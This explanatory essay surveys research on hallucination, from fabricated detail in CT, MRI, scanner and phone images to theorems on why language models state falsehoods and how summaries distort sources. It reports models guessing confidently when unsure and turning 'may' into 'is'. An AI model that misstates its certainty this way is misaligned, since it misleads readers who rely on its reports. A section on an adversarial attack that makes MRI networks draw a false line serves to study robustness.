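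These studies are too small to rule out rare fabrications. Suppose a program draws a false lesion in one patient in a hundred. A study of 26 patients would have a 77% chance of including no such case, and a study of 140 would have a 24% chance. A hospital that used the program to scan 10,000 people a year would get about a hundred false lesions.

### Counting faulty patches

To count errors systematically, researchers need a complete scan to compare with the reconstruction and a rule for deciding which differences matter. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration developed a method called sFRC that provides such a rule. It cuts both images into small patches and compares each pair at every level of detail, from broad shapes to fine texture.

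To do this, the method writes each patch as a sum of waves, where broad waves carry the shapes and short waves carry the fine detail. For all the waves of about the same length, which form a ring $q$, it computes the Fourier ring correlation:

$$\text{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum_{k \in q} \hat f_1(k)\, \hat f_2^*(k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in q} |\hat f_1(k)|^2 \; \sum_{k \in q} |\hat f_2(k)|^2}}$$

Here $\hat f_1(k)$ and $\hat f_2(k)$ give the strength and position of wave $k$ in the two patches, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. A value of 1 means the patches agree at that level of detail, and a value near 0 means they have nothing in common. The patches nearly always agree on broad shapes and disagree on the finest waves, because those are mostly noise. The method therefore finds the level of detail at which the patches stop agreeing and flags the patch if that level is too coarse.

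To set that point for computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays, the researchers marked false plaques, dents and distortions in five restored images and chose a limit that would catch them. They then applied the limit to 188 images that programs had enlarged fourfold, all of one patient. For MRI, they tuned the limit on one child's brain scan and tested it on four others.

| Images | Method | PSNR (decibels) | Patches flagged |
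|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth setting | Plain interpolation | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| CT, smooth setting | SRGAN network | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth setting | SR-WGAN network | 39.9 | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp setting | Plain interpolation | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| CT, sharp setting | SRGAN network | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp setting | SR-WGAN network | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full data | No restoration | 30.5 | 1.0% |
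| MRI, half the data | No restoration | 29.2 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the data | No restoration | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Neural network | 28.2 | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Total variation (no AI) | 28.1 | 21.4% |

The percentages include patches with lost detail as well as false detail, so they are not rates of fabrication. This is why plain interpolation, which only blurs, has by far the most flagged CT patches. By this measure, the networks reduced the number of faulty CT patches by a factor of five to ten.

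The remaining errors could still mislead a doctor. SRGAN turned one continuous loop of bowel into two, and it gave a strip of fat the brightness of air. Radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where none should be, so the second error could affect a diagnosis. The researchers also reviewed the flagged MRI patches with a medical officer, and nearly all contained an anomaly.

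SRGAN did worse with an unfamiliar scanner setting. It was trained on smooth images, and when it was tested on a sharper version of the same patient's scan, the number of flagged patches rose from 451 to 787, or about four per image. The MRI network was trained on scans of adults but tested on scans of children. It did better than the unprocessed shortened scan but no better than total variation, an older non-AI method, so faulty detail is not unique to AI.

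The CT limit is also lenient. Shrinking an image fourfold keeps only the coarsest quarter of its range of detail, and a patch passes if it agrees with the original up to about 32% of that range, so a program could invent everything finer without being flagged. The researchers also tested another program on a CT image made from only 36 X-ray views. At the same limit, the method flagged nothing. When they raised the limit to 48% and used smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and comparison with the full scan confirmed false dark bands and a smoothed bowel wall.

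### Large structures and small parts

The errors in these studies affect parts of an image. Iagaru and colleagues tested whether a network could also confuse whole scans. They searched more than 16,500 brain images for the pairs whose recordings were most alike when cut to an eighth of the usual data. Even for those pairs, a standard network reproduced details found in only one of the two images. No two whole images in the collection were similar enough for the network to confuse them.

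The results differed for single structures. The researchers made 2,000 altered scans in which they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, while barely changing what the scanner would have recorded. They discarded unsuitable pairs, leaving 1,686. The network usually drew a ventricle that matched neither the original nor the replacement.

A reconstruction can show the patient's brain accurately except for one part, and the accurate surroundings may make that part more convincing. They also reduce the error's effect on any score that averages over the whole image.

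### What quality scores notice

In the CT results, SR-WGAN had about half the squared error of SRGAN on the smooth images, but slightly more of its patches were flagged. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra flags may have been false alarms. They also argue that PSNR is inconsistent with the hallucinations they found in MRI, but their table gives that claim less support. Ranking the five MRI methods by PSNR gives almost the same order as ranking them by flags, and the one exception depends on a single patch.

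A sharper test requires many images in which researchers know exactly what is false. In *HalluGen*, Kim and colleagues made such a set from 1,450 brain images. They degraded each image to look as if it came from a cheap, weak scanner, then had a diffusion model restore it in three ways. One restoration was ordinary. In the other two, they steered the model away from the truth in one to three small areas, which contradicted the degraded image in one version and were consistent with it in the other.

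Two experts who saw the false areas mixed with ordinary restorations identified them correctly 50.5% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Kim and colleagues then compared scores by how often each one rates an image with false detail as worse than one without. A result of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. They also hand-labelled 300 outputs from three existing restoration programs. All the scores in the table except the last compare the restored image with the original.

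| Score | False detail that contradicts the observation | False detail consistent with the observation | Outputs of existing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS, which imitates human judgement | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE, their new score | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector, without the original | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

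The standard scores were close to useless, even though they are calculated by comparing each output with the original. LPIPS, which is meant to match human perception, did slightly worse than chance on the existing programs' outputs. Kim and colleagues also found cases in which a sharp image with false content scored better than a correct but slightly blurred one. Anyone who chooses between programs by these scores may therefore pick the one that fabricates more detail.

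SHAFE does better mainly because it gives the worst areas of the image most of the weight, while other scores take a plain average. Its result of 0.79 depends on which pretrained network it uses to describe the image. With another network, it scored well on the artificial errors but only 0.58 on the outputs of existing programs, the same as PSNR. The labels for those outputs are also uncertain, because two experts agreed poorly in a separate exercise about where the false areas were.

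The trained detector is more useful to a hospital, which has no original, because it needs only the degraded image and the restoration. It was better at finding errors that contradict the degraded image, as one would expect, because it can compare the two. For errors consistent with the degraded image, it can only have learned what this particular diffusion model's invented details tend to look like. On the existing programs' outputs, it would still choose the wrong image of a pair about a quarter of the time.

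### Provoking a false line

Buğday and colleagues deliberately tried to make MRI networks invent a specific detail. They drew a short white line across the centre of a reconstruction, then had an algorithm search for a change to the raw scan data that would make the network produce that line. The algorithm worked in 150 small steps and had to keep the change too small to see.

It succeeded almost every time with two well-known networks, on both knees and brains. The altered input differed from the original by 1% or 2% on average, while the reconstructions from the two inputs differed by 10% to 76%, depending on the network and body part. The damage often spread far beyond the line. Some reconstructed knees changed shape, and some reconstructed brains had grooves that did not exist.

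Buğday and colleagues then tested whether a hospital could detect the tampering without a clean copy of the scan. They assumed that tampering would not affect total variation reconstruction, and measured how much the network's image differed from the total variation image of the same data. If tampering increased this difference, a large difference could serve as a warning. But the differences for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely, because the two methods always produce somewhat different images and the false detail added little to that difference.

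The experiment is not enough to support their conclusion that such errors can easily arise from ordinary noise. Their algorithm searched for a change that would make the network draw one chosen line, and random noise is very unlikely to take that form. The results therefore do not show how often false features appear in normal use. Other researchers disagree about how fragile these networks are. Buğday and colleagues cite one study that found them resilient and another that found older methods vulnerable too.

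### What the training pictures contain

When no attacker is involved, a network's training images influence what it invents. Joseph Paul Cohen, Margaux Luck and Sina Honari demonstrated this in their 2018 paper *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to turn one type of brain MRI into another and varied how many of the target images contained tumours. The network removed tumours from patients' scans when none of the target images contained them, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when all of the target images did.

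The training had rewarded the network for outputs that, as a collection, resembled the target collection, which is realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense. The network could achieve this by changing what individual patients' images showed. The fastMRI networks instead learn from matched pairs, a shortened scan and a full scan of the same person, so training penalises a tumour in the wrong place and removes the incentive for wholesale changes.

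In 2020, PULSE, a face-enlarging program from researchers at Duke University, made the influence of training pictures widely known. It searches the faces a generative model can produce for one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred input. It can turn a 16-by-16-pixel face into one of 1,024 by 1,024. When users gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man.

The new face passed the consistency check because PULSE chose it to do so. The program had 256 pixels to match and more than a million to fill, so countless faces of different people would have fit equally well, and the generative model determined which one appeared. The researchers responded by warning that PULSE creates imaginary people and cannot identify anyone. Enlarging a suspect's face from security footage poses the same problem.

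Low-resolution satellite pictures are similarly ambiguous. Iagaru and colleagues searched satellite pictures for patches of land, 40 metres on a side, that would look the same at low resolution. Their search suggested that a patch in the middle of a forest could be farmland. They consider this unlikely, but the low-resolution picture could not rule it out. A person would dismiss the farmland because of the surrounding trees, but would be wrong if someone had cleared a field there.

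### Copies, phones and compressed files

In the medical studies, researchers could make a full scan and compare. Office scanners and phones often produce the only record that anyone keeps.

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers. On a building plan, three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three. In other documents, the scanners turned some 6s into 8s. To save space, the software looked for small patches that were alike, stored one and used it in place of the others. A wrong match produced a crisp but incorrect digit. Xerox later issued a software fix.

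The output met the weakest definition of realism, since every digit looked like a real one, even though no generative model was involved. A blurrier compression method would have left an unclear digit that a reader might have questioned. Offices tend to scan papers so that they can throw them away, and once the paper is gone, nobody can tell which digits in the archive have changed.

Phone cameras add detail in a similar way. In 2023 a Reddit user shrank and blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor and photographed it from across a dark room with a Samsung phone. The photograph had craters that the picture on the monitor lacked. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and enhances the detail.

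The same side of the moon always faces the earth, so the phone could predict its appearance accurately, and in a photograph of the real moon the added craters might well have been in the right places. In this test they were fabrications because the source was a blurred picture on a screen. Few other subjects are so predictable. A phone trained on shop signs, for example, can't predict the wording of a particular sign nearly as accurately.

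Google introduced a more general version in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro, which uses a generative model to fill in detail at zoom levels from 30x to 100x. The phone also saves the version without the generated detail and attaches a signed record of how it made the picture. Saving both versions is the more valuable safeguard because viewers can compare them to check what was invented, whereas the record only warns them that something may have been. Either safeguard can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or shares only the enhanced version.

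Generative compression could bring the same problem to ordinary image files. In *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020), Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues trained a decoder to fill in plausible texture, and viewers preferred its pictures to those of earlier methods that used more than twice as many bits. That preference is reasonable for holiday photographs, where exact detail rarely matters, but it is not evidence that small print or a distant face is reproduced correctly.

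Compression offers a protection that the scanner and the telephoto lens cannot, because the encoder has the original image. The encoder can decode its own file, compare the result with the original, and store corrections before anyone deletes that original. The corrections could be small. For example, a seven-character number plate, with each character a letter or a digit, contains about 36 bits, or less than five bytes.

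## Why language models state falsehoods when they write from memory

A language model that answers a question from memory has no original to compare its answer with. People have written down only some of the world's facts, and the model was trained on only part of that writing. In terms of the image problem, the world is the source, the training text is the observation, and the answer is a reconstruction. If no training document gives a retired dentist's date of birth, every date in the right decades belongs to the feasible set.

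A blurred photograph contains some trace of the number plate, but a language model's training text may contain no trace of a particular date. When the model answers, it also has only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, and not the text itself. The parameters may not preserve every detail in the text. A falsehood can therefore come from a detail that was missing from the text or one that was lost in training, and researchers have proved separate theorems about each case.

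### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a model to give high probability to real text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the same probabilities can be used to predict text or to write it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind unaided will nearly always write something false.

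The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth and phone numbers, which nobody can work out from the other facts in the training text. Arithmetic isn't arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's dates of birth, and 200,000 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that its fact would be missing from the remaining text. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same kind of writing would give facts missing from the training text. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

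The theorem also needs a definition of calibration for facts. A model is calibrated if the statements it writes with any given probability have that probability on average in real text. This requirement is weak, since a useless model that gives every plausible statement the same probability meets it. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and these real-text averages.

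A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen, because about 20% of real statements are of that kind. But it has no means of telling which unseen statements are true. With a century of possible dates, each person has one true date of birth and about 36,500 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The exact bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

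$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, and $\text{Mis}$ is the miscalibration. The ratio of true to false plausible statements is at most $e^{-s}$, and $n$ is the number of training statements. In the example, with $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms are 0.008 and 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false date at least 18.6% of the time.

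No general lower bound on the rate of falsehoods can be much higher than the once-seen share. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that, when this share is 20%, repeats a random fact from its training text 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of what it writes is false.

### How far the bound reaches

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The bound restricts calibrated models, and developers train a model further after pretraining, which can make it both more truthful and less calibrated. To bring the 18.6% down to zero, miscalibration has to reach at least 0.186. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice exam did become less calibrated after reinforcement learning, although the theorem concerns calibration over facts rather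 than exam answers.

The bound also does not explain some well-known errors, such as invented references. The title of a book or article usually appears in many places, so too few titles appear only once to force a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these inventions may have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything in its training text.

Kalai and Vempala derive their lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods by assuming that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, that nobody asks the model a question, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Dropping some of these assumptions would probably make falsehoods more common, but they concede that allowing several facts per document might make falsehoods rarer. The bound does not cover summaries, because a program can check a summary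 against its source text.

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. They prove, under most of the same assumptions, that a model with any innovation hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text does not remove the problem if the model still produces arbitrary statements of this kind that are not in the text. To avoid it, the model has to keep to statements in its training text or answer "I don't know."

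The result uses an odd definition of truth, in which a fact is anything that could appear in the source of the training text. If a model is trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

### Calibration compared with realism, and abstention with blur

In the theorem on realism and fidelity, a perfectly realistic program can still print the wrong digit on a particular plate. But if all real text were true, a perfectly realistic language model writing from memory would never state a falsehood, because its output would have exactly the same make-up as real text. Kalai and colleagues note that training a model this realistic would take a prohibitive amount of text.

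A model trained on less text can match how often real writing contains something new, but not which new things it contains. Such a model can be realistic only in its calibration. Its overall proportions are then correct, as with posterior sampling, but its individual answers are partly guesses.

A language model that writes "I don't know" instead of a date is like an image model that produces a blurred grey average instead of a clear digit. Both avoid a wrong answer, but they make the output less like the real collection. A model that writes "I don't know" far more often than people do is miscalibrated. But a single "I don't know" looks as natural as "inaudible" does in a transcript, and readers cannot miss it the way they can miss a blur.

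### Tests of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with simple models in which each item depends only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film entries listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' entries that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the share of false entries to be lower than the share of once-seen facts because the models also became less calibrated.

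The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated some models by counting a few training entries twice. Counting about 6% of the entries twice in some cases halved the number of falsehoods the models wrote.

They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. The same late repetition made GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations, but only by 8 to 10%. Most current chat models share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers could gain today.

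These experiments support the predicted relationship between rare facts, calibration and falsehood, but they do not test the exact inequality. Miao and Kearns treated it as a guide because the size of each effect varied a lot between models. Kalai and Vempala admit that measuring calibration over facts may be impractical for large models.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts. They compared writing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

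Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the much larger set of plausible errors. Suppose a test contains statements, half of them taken from real text and half of them random errors. Anyone can use a language model to judge each statement by accepting it if the model would write it with probability above $1/|E|$.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. The model writes each of these with a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than 10% of its output.

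Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects 15% of the real text. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, about 15% of its own output also consists of statements with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Valid statements can account for very little of that 15%, because there are so few of them compared with errors, and so nearly all of it is errors too. In total, about 25% of what the model writes is false, which is twice the judge's average error rate of 12.5%. In general,

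$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the miscalibration at this one threshold. Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to make $\kappa$ small. If the model's output contained too many or too few statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve its training score.

Anything that makes it hard for a model to judge whether a statement is true therefore also makes the model more likely to write false ones. Dates of birth are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Other statements are hard to judge because the model is poor at the task involved, such as counting letters. When asked ten times how many Ds there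 are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model that first spells out the word letter by letter gets the right answer, 1. Unusual questions and falsehoods in the training text also cause errors.

The newer theorem also fixes a weakness in the older one. If a birthday is only a day and a month, there are 364 false dates for each true one. With so few false dates, the third term of the 2024 bound is 0.82 at 99% confidence, which makes the bound uninformative. The 2025 version replaces that term with $2/364$, and it also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthdays appear once among 100 million training examples, a calibrated base model still gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

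Like the older theorem, this one restricts only calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe an uncalibrated program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

### When memory is too small

In the theorems so far, falsehoods arise from facts that the training text lacks or that the model judges badly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting without the first cause. Every fact appears in the training text, and the model may treat every other statement as false. They ask what happens when the model has too little memory to store the facts in full.

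The argument starts from the Bloom filter, a 1970 method for recording which items belong to a set without keeping a list. The filter starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, it uses a formula to convert the item into a few positions in the row, then changes those positions to 1. When checking an item later, it accepts the item if all of that item's positions are 1.

Suppose one fact sets positions 2, 7 and 9 to 1, and another sets 3, 7 and 12. The filter will always accept both facts. It will also accept a falsehood whose positions are 2, 3 and 12, although nobody stored it. The filter's answer is the same whether it is correct or mistaken, just as Xerox scans didn't mark the digits that the scanner had replaced.

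A filter that accepts every stored fact and a share $q$ of falsehoods needs at least $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts one falsehood in 1,024. If each fact has a million plausible false alternatives, the filter accepts about 977 falsehoods for every truth. Reducing that number to one takes about 20 bits per fact.

Guo and Li prove that the same limit applies to programs that return a degree of confidence $x$. They score each program by log-loss, a standard measure in training, which gives a penalty of $-\ln x$ for a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ for a falsehood. The best program gives all facts the same high confidence, most falsehoods zero, and a share $q$ of falsehoods the same confidence as the facts. Raising the threshold for acceptance therefore does not help, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts those falsehoods.

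This conclusion depends on the scoring. Log-loss is infinite if a program gives a fact zero confidence, so it rules out forgetting any fact completely. Under Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no answers, a program with an average of 10 bits per fact can reduce false acceptances from one in 1,024 to about one in 4 million by forgetting half its facts. It has to forget them during training, by storing some facts well instead of all of them badly. Even then, it will accept some falsehoods. To exclude them all, a program would have to reject everything or have memory that grows without limit as the number of possible falsehoods grows.

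Guo and Li trained tiny networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters among all strings of the same length. As the theorem predicts, some false strings received the same high confidence as the true ones. The networks used about 12% more memory than the minimum for their level of error. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones. A larger pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, used 14 to 22% more memory than the minimum when it learned 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers. However, the models only judged statements, and they may behave differently when they write.

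Large models have billions of parameters, but they use them for grammar, reasoning and everything else they learn. Guo and Li argue that the share left for arbitrary facts can be small.

A model can avoid this limit by looking facts up, because the theorem restricts only what the model itself stores. A database can hold each fact in full, and the model needs only to find it. If the database lacks the fact or the search misses it, the model must still either guess or abstain.

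### Covering more or erring less

A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating a few safe statements forever, so another group of theorems concerns how much of the truth a program can cover without making mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan started this work in 2024 with a game. An opponent chooses a set of valid statements from a known collection of possible sets, then reveals the statements in that set one at a time. After each one, the program must produce a valid statement that the opponent has not yet revealed.

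The main result, described in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), is that a program can always reach a point after which it makes no more mistakes if the collection of possible sets is countable, meaning that the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the program that Kleinberg and Mullainathan devised may cover only a vanishing share of the valid statements. Like the plate-reading program that always prints "3", it avoids mistakes by giving up variety.

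According to Kalai and colleagues, work by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues shows that, for many collections, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Kleinberg and Wei later found this conflict less severe when they measured coverage differently. They put all statements in a fixed order and measured what share of the valid ones a program eventually produces. They found a program that covers half of the valid statements and eventually stops making mistakes. Half is the most that anyone can guarantee, because the opponent who chooses the examples may reveal the other half first.

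The conflict returns if the program has deadlines. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give credit for a statement only if it appears by its deadline, and statements higher in the order have earlier deadlines. Suppose the valid items are either all whole numbers, or just the powers of two plus every number up to some unknown limit. For a very long time, the opponent reveals only powers of two and small numbers. A program that must eventually stop making mistakes has to output only those numbers, and if all whole numbers are valid, it has missed nearly all of its deadlines.

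Ganju and colleagues prove that the program can again cover half the valid statements on time if it is allowed to keep making mistakes at a rate that shrinks towards zero. The deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to a statement's place in the order, because even this program fails with proportional deadlines.

Panigrahi and colleagues studied uncountably large collections. For any error rate above zero, they constructed a collection for which that rate is the lowest any program can achieve. For another collection, no program can keep its error rate below 100%.

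All these results assume a heavily idealised setting in which the examples are always true, every valid statement eventually appears, the program knows the full collection of possible sets, and the game never ends. The collections are mathematical constructions that may look nothing like human knowledge. The theorems show that correctness and coverage can conflict in principle, but they don't give an error rate for any real model.

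### Why models go on guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to make them more truthful, and the resulting models can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could score better than abstaining but never worse.

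They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For someone who is right with probability $c$, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. If the threshold is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and a program that is 70% sure that a smudged digit is a 3 should answer. If the threshold is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula), and the program should leave the digit blank.

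Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Ordinary grading ranks the model that guesses above the one that doesn't, even though the first gives 30 false answers and the second gives none. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests, because adding a few specialised hallucination tests would leave most of the rewards for guessing in place. Giving models a search engine does not change those rewards, since a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing.

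The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain how much of current models' guessing it explains, because the paper surveys how tests award points and does not compare models trained under different grading rules.

Abstention also has a limit that no grading rule can remove. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers programs that answer yes, no or "abstain" to questions in formal mathematics. A program that always abstains is never wrong, so a program's usefulness depends on how many questions it can safely answer. In a standard theory of arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on statements that are neither. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only.

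### What laboratories measure

OpenAI tested models on thousands of prompts that imitate real conversations and had another AI system check the answers on the web. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error. A response usually makes several claims, so a low error rate per claim can still leave many readers with a false statement.

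Error rates are much higher on questions that test memory for obscure facts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on the SimpleQA Verified test. It gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time on deliberately hard questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. That was the lowest rate among the models compared, partly because the model answered some questions by saying it was unsure.

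Newer models are not always better at avoiding false statements. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. However, its assessment of Claude Opus 5 found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. All these models predate autumn 2026. The tests differ too much to be used to rank the laboratories.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of the problem with grading. Anthropic found that, on factual questions answered from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement.

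## Errors in summaries, transcripts and reports made from a source

A language model that summarises a document can work from the text instead of from memory, and anyone can compare each statement in the summary with that text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that errors must occur when a model works from a supplied text. A program that can recognise a mistake by comparing a summary with its source can also discard summaries that contain one. Kalai and Vempala add that OpenAI reported a greater reduction in errors of this kind than in errors made from memory.

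A summary still has to leave things out, and the document itself may be incomplete. When part of a meeting is inaudible, or people settle something in the corridor afterwards, the transcript fits several versions of what happened, so a summary can agree with the whole transcript and still be wrong about the meeting.

### Six errors in one set of minutes

Suppose the transcript of a school board meeting reads:

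> Reyes said that the new boilers might cut heating costs. In a trial last winter at two of the town's nine schools, bills fell by 12%. Okafor pointed out that both schools had also got new windows. The board approved a budget of [inaudible] thousand pounds.

A summary could go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The boilers come with a ten-year guarantee. | Nobody mentioned a guarantee. |
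| Wrong attribution | Reyes pointed out that both schools had new windows. | Okafor pointed this out. |
| Dropped qualification | Reyes said that the boilers will cut heating costs. | Reyes said only that they might. |
| Overgeneralised finding | The boilers reduce school heating bills by 12%. | The figure comes from two schools in one winter. |
| Smoothed-over gap | The board approved a budget of £80,000. | The amount is inaudible. |
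| Misleading omission | Bills fell by 12% in a trial at two schools, and the board approved a budget. | The new windows may explain the saving. |

If the board did approve £80,000, that sentence is true, but only by luck. The misleading omission is the hardest error to catch. Everything in the sentence about the boilers is true, so checking it against the transcript reveals nothing wrong, but a reader will credit the boilers with a saving that may have come from the windows.

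### Clinical trials and other long documents

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the records of 200 completed clinical trials. Each model wrote three summaries of every trial, one each for healthcare providers, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment, making 1,800 in total. Williams instructed the models not to use information from outside the record and to acknowledge missing data.

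One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy and 2.71 for balanced selection of results. An average of 1.55 means that at least 45% of these outputs scored 1. That is a poor result for models that were explicitly allowed to leave gaps, though it depends on one person's judgement of a small sample.

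Asgari and colleagues found far fewer errors in a larger study cited by Williams. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The rate is lower partly because the study counted sentences instead of whole documents. If errors fall at random, 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination at that rate, and 12% would contain a major one.

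People still write more faithful summaries than models do, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). For each of 1,820 items, three raters ranked one human summary and summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The material ranged from Chinese web novels and scientific papers to EU laws. The raters put the human summary ahead of the model's 66 to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of material.

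On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human ones for coherence. Earlier studies often found that readers preferred model summaries, and Liu and colleagues suspect that smooth writing swayed readers who had to give one overall verdict. Their raters also ranked the summaries overall but still preferred the human ones, perhaps because they had to score each quality separately too.

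The human lead in faithfulness grew with the length of the document. When language models rated the summaries of scientific papers, the lead was 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest. To check whether the models had seen the human summaries in training, Liu and colleagues had people write 120 new ones, and the lead widened on all five types of material. Laboratories have released stronger models since this test in spring 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

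### Lost doubts and widened claims

Models often make uncertain statements sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The level of certainty changed in 12.5 to 75.3% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for an empty space on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase said the disease was the cause.

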